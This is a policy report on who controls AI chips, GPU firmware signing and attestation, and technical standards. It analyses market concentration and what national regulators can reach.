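# Control over AI chips, firmware and technical standards, and how regulation can reach it

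## What lies beneath an AI system, and what control of it gives

AI systems depend on computer chips, on the firmware that starts and runs those chips, and on the technical standards and certificates that determine which products are acceptable. A fairly small number of companies, private committees and governments control these lower layers of AI. Their decisions can affect every AI system built on those layers, and the government of the country where a system runs may have no say. Much of the law on AI covers models and their uses, and those rules do not automatically bind a chip designer in California or a standards committee in Geneva.

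### One request, followed downwards

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article on market power in the industry, uses a request to ChatGPT for a joke about AI to show what lies beneath a single answer. ChatGPT is the application, the part the user sees. It passes the request to a model, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the system produces useful text. The model runs in a data centre, a building full of servers with the power, cooling and network links to keep them running. In the article's example, the model is GPT-4 and the data centre belongs to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. GPT-4 has long since been superseded, but applications still depend on models, and models on data centres. The company that runs a data centre is its operator, and it need not come from the country where the building stands.

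The calculation happens on chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for images but suit AI because they do many calculations at once. Nvidia designs the chips in this example, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* traces the supply chain further, to ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the finest circuits, and to the few firms that sell chip-design software. It also describes CUDA, the software through which AI programs use Nvidia's chips. CUDA is so widely used that it has become an industry standard in practice.

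Firmware is the software, stored in a device, that starts the hardware and controls its basic functions. The chip's maker usually writes the firmware and keeps updating it after the sale. A chip that checks signatures will run only firmware that the maker has cryptographically signed. Some chips can also produce an attestation, a signed report of what the chip is and what firmware it runs. Another party, called the verifier, checks the report and declares a pass or a fail.

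Standards and conformity assessment also lie beneath an AI system. A standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements or test methods for a product or process. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI, ISO/IEC 27001, which data centre operators commonly follow, covers information security, and IEC 62368-1 covers the electrical safety of the server. Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets legal requirements. In the EU, the outside body is often a notified body, which is an organisation that a member country has designated for the work and is frequently a private company. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act brings firmware and other software and hardware products into this system. These documents play no part in processing a user's request, which is probably why diagrams of the "AI stack" tend to omit them. The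 law review article has four layers (hardware, cloud, models and applications) and does not include firmware or certification among them.

### Four powers

Control of a lower layer can give its holder up to four powers:

- to deny, by refusing supply or updates
- to observe, by collecting reports on where a chip is or what it does
- to alter, by changing a chip's behaviour through an update
- to define, by deciding what counts as compliant

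*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a shorter list, arguing that computing power can improve society's capacity to govern AI through visibility, allocation and enforcement. Those are things a regulator might want from chips. The list of four instead covers what the holder of control can do. That holder may well be a company or a committee, which can alter and define without any government asking it to.

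The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) set out the theory behind denying and observing in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argue that global networks grow hubs because newcomers join where most others already are and then find it hard to leave. A state with legal authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their cases is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. It served roughly 500 firms in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions by 2016. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT for both purposes as long as they agreed. The United States could observe internet traffic alone, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut off. A state can therefore have one power without the other, so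 a draft regulation that deals with one does not automatically deal with both.

Chips fit this theory imperfectly. Banks use SWIFT for every payment, but a seller hands over a chip only once. The computer engineer Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on checking who uses a chip after the sale and detecting its diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. Firmware can reconnect the buyer and the seller, because the buyer comes back for updates and the chip can send reports. The theory also has to be extended to cover companies, because Farrell and Newman write about states. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence in terms of any "actor" that can exploit its position in a network, which could include a chip maker acting on its own behalf.

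*Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (Lessig, 2000) helps explain the power to alter. Lessig, a legal scholar, argues that code, meaning "the software and hardware" of the internet, regulates behaviour much as law does, by making some things easy and others impossible. For example, the music program RealJukebox secretly searched users' hard disks and reported back to its maker without their agreement. The company defended this at first and then promised to stop. A firmware update can change a chip's behaviour in the same way, and fewer people would notice because firmware sits further down in the system. Lessig thinks law can still limit what code does. If it treated such data as the user's property, taking them without permission would be theft. But when government steps aside, he concludes, private interests choose the values that the code embodies.

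Private bodies hold most of the power to define technical standards. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli report in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) that two non-governmental bodies, ISO and the IEC, account for 85 percent of international product standards. They surveyed more than two thousand firms and held over two hundred interviews, and found that rule-making in such bodies is highly political but that states play little part in it. A country's influence depends on whether its firms hear of a new standard early and agree on a common position. In their data, this favoured Europeans in product standards and Americans in financial reporting. The survey predates standards for AI, so the countries with the most influence may have changed. The link between domestic coordination and influence is harder to dismiss, because it follows from how the committees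 work.

Each power takes a different form at each layer:

| Power | Over chips | Over firmware | Over standards and certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Refuse to sell, or to license a sale | Withhold updates | Refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| Observe | Keep sales records, inspect sites | Collect reports of location or use | Demand test results and design documents |
| Alter | Change the next generation's design | Change chips already in use | Revise the standard |
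| Define | Choose what the hardware can measure | Choose which attestations pass | Write the requirements and the tests |

The firmware column deserves the most attention from drafters, because only firmware lets whoever controls it act remotely on a chip that someone else already owns. Some of the technology for this exists. Ansari notes that Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip already has counters for calculations, memory use and power. But Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari rates them weak against anyone determined to cheat.

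### How these powers escape a government

Whoever holds this control is often abroad. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that US export controls on Nvidia chips long delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Building data centres at home is only a partial remedy, because foreign companies may operate them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share by value was 56%. These figures are rough, because the study used investment as a stand-in for computing power and could not identify an operator for about half the projects. A country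 has jurisdiction over data centres on its territory, but international law also lets a state regulate its own companies wherever they act, so two governments can claim authority over the same data centre.

Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services to governments that worry about depending on foreign suppliers. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these services often change the form of that dependence without ending it. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, and the researchers reasonably read this as an admission that such an order could come. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) sets a more demanding test. It equates sovereignty with operational control, meaning the ability to observe the system, make and validate decisions, and act on them locally. A data centre can keep all its data within the country's borders and still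 fail that test if only a foreign company can change its firmware.

In other cases the law can reach the holder but does not cover the layer. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The rule applies to models and relies on developers to report their own figures. Ansari found no independent technical means of checking such figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom. The chip could in principle supply the evidence, but a duty on the model's developer does not oblige the chip's maker to build a trustworthy meter. Wording can close this sort of gap. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, defines a "chip security mechanism" to include one enabled by software, firmware or hardware as well as a physical one, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

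A government may also have both the jurisdiction and the statute but not know enough to use them. The same bill, for example, would require some means of checking where exported AI chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a member of Congress who cosponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's own representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Foster has an interest in the answer, so his account is not conclusive, but it shows a legislature depending on the regulated company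 to learn whether its bill can work. Büthe and Mattli give the same shortage of expertise as one reason why governments delegated rule-making to private bodies.

To enforce its rules, a country needs an alternative to the supplier as well as knowledge. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that if a country has no fallback capacity of its own, others can disregard its rules precisely when they matter most. A supplier that would rather leave the market than comply can then refuse, expecting the regulator to back down. This risk depends on how concentrated the market is. Edward Fishman, writing in Foreign Affairs, argues that a near monopoly creates a chokepoint but market leadership alone does not, and he includes AI chips among his examples. Where several suppliers compete, a regulator can risk losing one of them.

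### The opposite worry

A government that closes all these gaps for itself may widen them for everyone else. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require new AI chips to attest securely to their location in order to function. This would help the state that runs the check find smuggled chips, but it would also let that state stop the computers of a hospital or ministry in another country, either by declaring that they had failed the check or by changing which places pass. The state would gain this power by introducing the check, without separately deciding to cut anyone off.

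*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favours governance through hardware but takes this objection seriously, citing the researcher Lennart Heim's observation that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from using such chips. It proposes that no single government, vendor or regulator should hold sole authority over enforcement, that several countries should have to authorise any shutdown, and that attestation protocols should be open standards. This seems right as far as it goes, but a shutdown that needs several governments' consent will be slower, and one of them may refuse, just as the use of SWIFT depended on agreement among allies. Smaller countries have the most to gain from accepting this trade-off, because they cannot command the supplier but its home government can.

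### Where a drafter starts

Drafting therefore begins with finding out who supplies the chips and who controls the firmware, because a rule addressed to the data centre operator achieves little if only the chip maker can carry it out. The next step is the political decision about who, if anyone, may control chips remotely, which should be made before engineers build that function in. Statutes usually leave technical detail to standards bodies and certifiers, so the drafter then has to specify who supervises them and what happens when they fail. The drafter can sensibly write the scope, naming chips and firmware, only after settling these points, and then write the requirements. Enforcement against suppliers abroad comes last in the text, but the drafter needs to consider it from the start, so that some company, importer or operator within the government's reach is answerable for each duty.

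## Finding out who controls the supply of chips

The company named on a chip is only one of several that can hold up its supply. An AI accelerator (a GPU or another chip specialised for AI) depends on at least eight markets, and the leading firm in one is often a customer of the leading firm in another. For each market, a drafter needs to know the leader's share, the nearest substitute, how long buyers would take to switch, and which country's law applies to the leader.

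### The eight stages

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon wafers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Packaging joins the processor and HBM into one unit, and TSMC calls its packaging process CoWoS. Interconnect is the equipment that links many accelerators so they can work on one task.

| Stage | Leading firm and legal home | Share | Nearest substitute | Likely time to switch |
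|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, United States | About 60% of AI computing power (2026) | AMD, Google | Months for a prepared buyer, years to design a new chip |
| Design software | Cadence and Synopsys, United States; Arm, United Kingdom | Over 60% between them (2025) | Each other | One chip generation, a year or two |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Taiwan | About 90% of the most advanced chips (2024) | Samsung, Intel | Two years or more |
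| Lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | All machines of the newest type | None | Beyond 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, South Korea | Over 50% (2025) | Samsung, Micron | Months, if they have output to spare |
| Packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | Nearly all high-end accelerators (2025) | Samsung, Intel | A year or more |
| Interconnect | Nvidia, United States | No reliable figure | Broadcom, in-house designs | The next large purchase |
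| Programming software | Nvidia (CUDA), United States | The standard in practice | AMD's, Google's and Huawei's own software | Weeks to years, depending on the code |

Most of these shares come from the OECD. The newer accelerator figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google, and the chips they are betting* (2026), and the packaging figure from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the supply of AI chips. Market studies seldom give switching times, so the last column gives rough estimates of how long the work would take. Designers release new accelerators every one or two years, according to the OECD, and a factory for the most advanced chips takes years to build. Moving a design between existing factories is also slow, because each factory issues its own development kit and the design software follows the kit. A chip laid out for TSMC therefore needs new engineering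 before Samsung can make it.

ASML has the strongest position of all. Nikon and Canon also make lithography machines, but neither has a working extreme ultraviolet machine, which the newest chips require. China is trying to build advanced machines, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect none to work until after 2030. ASML itself depends on a subsidiary of the German firm Carl Zeiss for its optical parts, and owns only 24.9% of that subsidiary. Germany may therefore have some hold over a Dutch monopoly, so it helps to check a company's own suppliers before recording which country it legally falls under.

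### Calculating the index

Economists usually summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so leaving a few small firms out of the data barely changes the score. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

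Accelerators differ so much in computing power that counting chips can mislead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts sales into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips sold. A seventh-generation Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), one of the accelerators Google designs for itself, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

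For the fourth quarter of 2025, Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. As percentages of the total, the sum is:

65.5² + 21.6² + 5.0² + 4.9² + 2.9² ≈ 4,800

Nvidia contributes about 4,300 of that, so the leader's share alone is enough to put limits on the index. If Nvidia had 60% of the market in November 2026, the index was at least 60² = 3,600. It was at most 60² + 40² = 5,200, which assumes a single rival held the other 40%.

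### Choosing what to count

The answer depends heavily on the denominator. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* make it possible to calculate the index in several ways for the third quarter of 2025:

| What to count | Nvidia's share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 43% | 3,100 |
| Computing power sold | 64% | 4,650 |
| Computing power installed | 66% | 4,800 |
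| Computing power sold to outsiders | 88% | 7,760 |

"Installed" here means everything sold since 2022, including chips that owners have since retired. "Outsiders" excludes Google and Amazon, which at that time made accelerators for their own data centres and did not sell them. Nvidia's share is lowest by chip count because its average chip that quarter was more than twice as powerful as Google's. Counting chips distorts the comparison with Huawei even more. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make about 6 million, but they expect Huawei's chips to supply only roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia's.

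These different counts probably explain why press reports disagree so much about Nvidia's share. Hindustan Times gives it three-fifths of AI computing power. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives it about 90% of the accelerator market. In the Voronoi figures, Nvidia has 65.5% of everything shipped and 89% of what outsiders could buy, so both reports may be right about different markets.

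Which count to use depends on the rule. A duty that attaches to each device, such as registering it, calls for a count of chips. A rule about who can train very large models calls for computing power. For a government asking what its hospitals and universities could buy if Nvidia refused to supply them, only the outside market matters, because a chip inside Google's data centre is no use as a replacement. Google can rent out time on that chip, but then the customer depends on Google. (Chips that nobody ever sells also raise a problem of legal scope.)

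These numbers are imprecise. Epoch AI's ranges mostly span a factor of about two, and Amazon's figures are the weakest. The January 2026 estimate put Amazon's new chips for the third quarter of 2025 at 575,000, but a later estimate put them at 290,000. The table uses the lower number; with the higher one, the index for chips falls to about 2,800. The H100-equivalent is also only a comparison of specifications, and it ignores memory and the speed of links between chips, which matter a great deal when running a model. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a new index that includes them. By this measure, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for plain computing power.

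Anyone drafting rules for operators should also measure who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone held about a quarter of the world's total.

### What the share leaves out

A firm's power depends on how quickly its customers can switch to another supplier, so a firm with a large market share can have less power than a much smaller one. The entire market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for example, was worth about $35 billion in 2025, while Epoch AI puts Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products at $111 billion for February to October of that year alone. Yet Nvidia cannot finish one of its leading accelerators without HBM, and only three firms make most of it.

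The scarce part also changes from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024. TSMC then expanded that capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 within a year, and by the end of 2025 the four were using 84%. Memory became tighter over the same period. The four took about 66% of the world's HBM in 2024 and about 90% in 2025, partly because Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it, compared with 80 in the H100. A rule written in early 2025 to cover packaging would have been incomplete by the end of the year because it left out the memory makers. A statute should therefore probably put the list of critical suppliers in a schedule that a minister or agency can update.

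AI designers depend on TSMC far more than TSMC depends on any one of them. TSMC has roughly 90% of advanced manufacturing capacity, but the same four AI designers used only about 10% of its advanced wafers in 2025, and Apple alone probably bought more of the newest wafers than all four together.

At the other end of the chain, software makes it expensive for customers to switch suppliers. A customer who moves from Nvidia to AMD has to replace the parts of its code that rely on CUDA, check that the results still agree, and tune the program again for speed, because code written to suit one chip's memory often runs slowly on another. The more code a customer has, the more this costs. A rival may therefore have to offer a large discount to win the sale.

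The evidence on how strongly CUDA ties customers to Nvidia is mixed. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, counts which chips researchers mention in open papers. Nvidia's chips still dominate. Mentions of AMD's chips nearly doubled in a year but only reached 472, and mentions of Google's TPUs fell by 7%. But TPU mentions fell while Google was rapidly increasing production, so open papers are a poor guide to what the largest buyers do. Those buyers can afford engineers to rewrite their software for other chips. The AI company Anthropic, for example, wanted at least a million TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. CUDA probably ties universities, small companies and governments to Nvidia more firmly than it ties the big AI developers.

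Nvidia's hold on components is a second kind of lock-in. It took 69% of the world's HBM in 2025, up from 46% the year before, and 58.5% of CoWoS capacity. A rival with a good chip and good software may still be unable to get enough parts. Huxiu reports that Nvidia earns a 75% margin on accelerators that sell for around $30,000, about 20 percentage points more than its closest competitor. That margin suggests customers have few alternatives, although a general shortage would also raise it.

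### The competition inquiries

Authorities in the United States, the EU, France and China have all looked at Nvidia or its markets, and the OECD cites reports or decisions from each. Their work has reached very different stages.

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the US Department of Justice had sent Nvidia a subpoena, which is a demand for evidence and not an accusation. Nvidia denied having received one. In December 2024, the European Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a company whose software divides work among GPUs. That decision covers only the merger and does not settle whether Nvidia has abused its position.

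France's competition authority published an opinion on cloud computing in 2023 and another on generative AI in 2024. Such opinions describe problems in a market without finding any company guilty. The authority also searched the premises of a graphics card company in September 2023, which press reports identified as Nvidia.

China has gone furthest. In September 2025 its market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the anti-monopoly law, and said it would keep investigating. The case concerns the conditions China set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of interconnect equipment. The regulator announced the finding during a dispute between China and the United States over chips, so it is weak evidence about competition itself.

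All of these steps are more than a year old, so a drafter should ask each authority for its current position before relying on them. They are also of limited use to the drafter, because a competition authority can punish an abuse or block a merger, but a company can control a critical stage without doing anything unlawful.

### Whether concentration is falling

Competition in AI chips has increased. In 2025 the OECD wrote that the big technology companies typically offered their own chips only through their own clouds, but Google and Amazon now sell theirs to others. Huxiu cites an estimate that about 150 companies are working on more than 200 AI chip designs. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic has arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that OpenAI's first chip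 has begun to ship.

So far, though, this has not reduced Nvidia's share by much. Excluding Amazon, whose figures are very uncertain, Epoch AI's quarterly estimates give Nvidia 68% of the computing power sold in the third quarter of 2024 and 68% a year later. Google rose from 15% to 23%, taking share from AMD, which fell from 14% to 6%. The index rose slightly, from about 5,000 to 5,150.

The figures for 2026 are less complete. Shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, double the quarter before, according to Epoch AI. The whole market has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If it kept to that rate, buyers took delivery of some 9 million H100-equivalents in the quarter, and Google's share was still a little over a fifth. AMD may have recovered some ground, as its data centre revenue more than doubled to $6.7 billion in the latest quarter that Huxiu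 reports, though this includes ordinary server processors. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's dominance spreading to inference (running finished models, as opposed to training them), where many people expected its rivals to do best.

The index seems most likely to fall in the outside market, where it was about 8,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025. If Google had sold half of that quarter's TPUs to other companies, and nothing else had changed, the index would have been about 6,300. That is still very high, but buyers would have had a second large supplier.

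Chinese chips matter mostly inside China. According to the OECD, Huawei had an estimated 28% of the Chinese accelerator market in 2025 and Nvidia had 54%, and China may become a separate market. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei's main chip for 2026 has half the computing power of Nvidia's 2022 H100, and they expect Huawei to remain about four years behind in 2030. US export controls are a large part of the reason, because they keep the best lithography machines out of China. A country that buys Huawei's chips to escape American control will get a real alternative, but the chips will be slower and the country will depend on the Chinese government instead.

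In-house chips also do little to reduce concentration further up the supply chain. Google designs the general architecture of a TPU, but Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom also works on OpenAI's chip. TSMC's management said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. When Google takes a customer from Nvidia, the market for chip designs becomes less concentrated, but TSMC still makes the chip and Broadcom gains influence.

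### Private power or a convenient place to regulate

People draw opposite conclusions from this. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* treats concentration as a danger in itself. In a shortage, the leading supplier can decide which customers get chips and which wait, though nobody elected it to do so. It can also use its position in one market to win another, for example by favouring buyers who take its interconnect equipment along with its GPUs, although none of the inquiries has established that Nvidia does this. On this view, the government should make it easier for customers to switch suppliers and be wary of rules that only the largest firm can afford to follow.

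*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, gives the concentrated supply chain as one reason why chips are a good place to regulate AI. A duty that binds five designers covers the great majority of new AI computing power. If the 150 companies now working on AI chips each had a small share of the market, an inspector would have far more designs to examine, and a firm that wanted to avoid the rule could more easily find a supplier not bound by it.

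This advantage goes mainly to the governments of the countries where the suppliers are based. The index for the fourth quarter of 2025 rises from 4,800 to about 9,400 if all American designers are counted as one. Foreign buyers can choose between Nvidia and Google, but they have hardly any choice of jurisdiction. The United States can regulate almost every important designer under its own law, Taiwan can regulate the main factory owner, and the Netherlands can regulate ASML. A government with no such company in its country depends on these suppliers but can't control them, unless its market is large enough that they will accept conditions to stay in it.

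The two views conflict less than they seem to, at least for accelerators. Four designers of equal size would give a concentration index of 2,500, far below today's level, and a regulator would still have only four companies to deal with. Encouraging a few strong rivals, and making software easier to move between their chips, would make customers less dependent on Nvidia while leaving the industry possible to inspect. This will not work for lithography, because there is no second supplier to encourage.

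## Finding out who controls the firmware

A GPU's maker still controls which firmware the chip accepts after selling it, although the buyer can choose which programs to run. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the most useful to examine because they dominate the market and outside researchers have discovered much about how they work internally.

### How a data-centre GPU starts

The Linux kernel documentation, in *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, gives the sequence for Hopper and Blackwell, the GPU generations that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and 2024:

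1. When power reaches the GPU, a small security processor inside it starts running code from read-only memory. Nobody can change this code after manufacture. It is the chip's root of trust, and every later check rests on it.
2. The driver, the program through which the server's operating system controls the GPU, waits for the security processor to finish starting. It then sends the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. (A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.)
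3. The security processor checks the signature. If the check fails, it returns an error and the firmware does not run.
4. If the check succeeds, this first piece of firmware runs. It then checks and loads a larger piece, which manages the GPU from then on.
5. The driver connects to that firmware, and programs can use the GPU.

The signature check uses a pair of linked keys. Nvidia keeps the private key and signs with it, while the chip needs only the public one. These GPUs use the RSA system, in which (leaving out some padding) Nvidia takes the hash h of the firmware and computes

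s = h^d mod n

Here d is the private key, n is a public number with about 925 digits, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The chip computes s^e mod n, where e is another public number, and gets h back. If h matches the hash of the firmware it received, the signature is good. To get d, an attacker has to find the prime factors of n.

The chip must also verify that the public key is really Nvidia's. Nvidia stores a hash of its public key in fuses on its BlueField processors, which handle networking in data centres. These fuses are tiny links that an electric current can permanently break. Nvidia presumably does something similar on its GPUs.

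*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that some boards with Nvidia's H100 have a separate controller from Microchip, another American company, which also checks the security processor's firmware. It also reports that Nvidia packages the firmware from steps 2 to 4 with its driver, so the server loads it onto the chip at every start.

Signatures alone do not keep out old firmware, because a signature stays valid even after someone finds a security hole in the code. Chips block old versions by storing a minimum version number that can only go up. On Nvidia's automotive platform, if the customer has opted in, the start-up code blows another fuse after certain updates, and older versions then no longer run. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* describes a similar one-way step for servers with Hopper GPUs, where operators who use the Secure AI features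 with firmware 1.8.0 or later have no supported way back to 1.7.1. "Not supported" could mean that the hardware blocks the older version or only that Nvidia won't help, so it is worth testing the downgrade on a spare board.

Some changes don't require new firmware. The security processor also accepts commands that change stored settings, such as those for memory error correction or the links between GPUs. A rule that covered only firmware updates would miss these changes.

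### How Nvidia checks a running chip

The checks at start-up protect the chip, but they prove nothing to someone elsewhere, such as a hospital that rents the GPU from a cloud company. Attestation is meant to supply that proof. Gu and colleagues describe how it works on an H100:

1. The party that wants proof sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The GPU produces a report with 64 records, each containing a hash of some component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
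3. The GPU signs the report. It derives the signing key from a secret fixed in the chip at manufacture mixed with hashes of its firmware, so different firmware gives a different key.
4. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from that key up to Nvidia's own root certificate, and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
5. The verifier fetches Nvidia's reference values, which are the hashes that the correct firmware should give, and compares them with the report. Any mismatch is a failure.

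Most customers can leave the last two steps to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. When Nvidia builds the firmware and the driver, it creates the reference values, signs them and keeps them in a central repository. Nvidia makes the chip, signs the firmware, decides which values count as correct and runs the service that checks them.

The GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads, but Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver itself, according to an answer on the company's developer forum (*What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*). Passing attestation also does not show who is using the GPU or for what.

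### Who holds the signing key?

Nvidia controls the firmware on its data-centre GPUs. This is a choice, because on Jetson, its range of small computers for robots and other devices, Nvidia has customers generate their own keys and burn them into the fuses.

Besides identifying Nvidia as the signer, an investigator should also find out where the company keeps its private key, how many people must agree before anyone uses it, and which governments could order the company to sign something. The same server also contains firmware signed by other companies. For example, Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which hides a customer's data from the operator of the server, works only with a central processor that offers the same protection, such as one from Intel or AMD. An agreement with Nvidia alone would not cover those companies' keys.

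Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining shows what a vendor can do with this kind of control. In February 2021, when miners were buying up graphics cards intended for games, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another, so users could not remove the limit just by altering the driver. In May Nvidia extended the limit to new units of several other cards. It also sold separate cards for mining, so it had a commercial motive besides keeping gamers supplied.

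In March 2021 Nvidia released a test driver that mistakenly lifted the limit on some machines, and by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash was offering software that restored full speed. So a vendor can make a chip treat one kind of calculation differently from others, but determined owners may find a way round it. The case is weaker evidence that Nvidia would slow down chips already in use, because the company announced the limit before the RTX 3060 went on sale and did not apply it to existing cards.

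Hackers can also steal signing keys. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, demanded that it remove the limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards, and leaked two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted them, and criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia's software. These certificates were not for signing GPU firmware. The theft of a firmware key could be much harder to repair, because the chips' read-only code would keep accepting it unless Nvidia had built in a way to retire it.

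### Can the owner refuse an update or keep an old version?

In ordinary use, a chip's owner can refuse new firmware. The server loads much of the firmware onto the chip at each start, and this firmware comes with the driver, so an owner who keeps the old driver also keeps the old firmware. But new versions of CUDA often need a newer driver, and an operator who wants to run the latest AI software then has to accept the new firmware too.

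Confidential computing gives the owner less freedom, because Nvidia can revoke the certificate behind an old version's reference values. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* calls such a version "no longer usable" and tells the user to switch to another. If Nvidia has revoked a certificate in the GPU's own chain, the guide recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. Revocation does not physically disable the chip, but customers who require it to pass attestation before they send any data will not use it, and a cloud company with many such customers would lose their business on that hardware. Nvidia can also take the milder step of putting a certificate on hold, which produces a warning, according to its *GPU Claims*.

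An owner may therefore be able to keep a firmware version installed but not reinstall it later, or to run it but not pass attestation with it. Each of these abilities needs its own test.

### Can anyone else verify?

Others can repeat the comparison but still need Nvidia's data. A wiki page of the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, explains how anyone can query Nvidia's public server for the signed reference values. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes Nvidia software that lets owners do the comparison on their own machines, but the software still contacts Nvidia for the reference values and to check for revoked certificates.

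Intel sells its own attestation service, but it mostly doesn't provide an independent check of Nvidia's GPUs. The service checks Intel's own processor and forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia, and if Nvidia's service is down, the customer gets no result (Intel, 2026). Intel can also run the comparison locally, but it still uses Nvidia's reference values and revocation data. A rule that required only "verification by an independent party" would probably accept this arrangement, even though the GPU check relies on Nvidia.

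Checking firmware for flaws or hidden functions is much harder than identifying it. A matching hash shows only that the chip runs the firmware Nvidia released. Most of the code is secret. To check it properly, an outside laboratory would need the source code and a way to compile it into firmware with the same hash.

Gu and colleagues show how far outsiders can get without that. They turned on the H100's confidential mode and tried to read every address in the block of control registers that the server can reach, about 4.2 million of them. Nearly all returned zero, as one would hope if the GPU is hiding them. But 1,042 returned other values, and no public document explains what they all do. The researchers also found that the driver and the GPU encrypt the content of their messages but leave most of the accompanying labels readable. An attacker who controls the server could use these labels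 to follow what the GPU is doing and perhaps to repeat or reorder commands. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. Such testing is valuable, but it cannot establish that there are no other weaknesses.

### What stops working if the vendor withdraws its services?

The effects would probably arrive at different times:

| What the owner relies on | Likely effect if Nvidia withdraws | When |
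|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computing | Continues on the installed firmware | No fixed end |
| Security fixes and support for new software | Stop | At once |
| Attestation by Nvidia, or by Intel using Nvidia's service | Gives no result | At once |
| Attestation on the owner's machines with stored data | Continues for a while, then fails | When the stored data expires |
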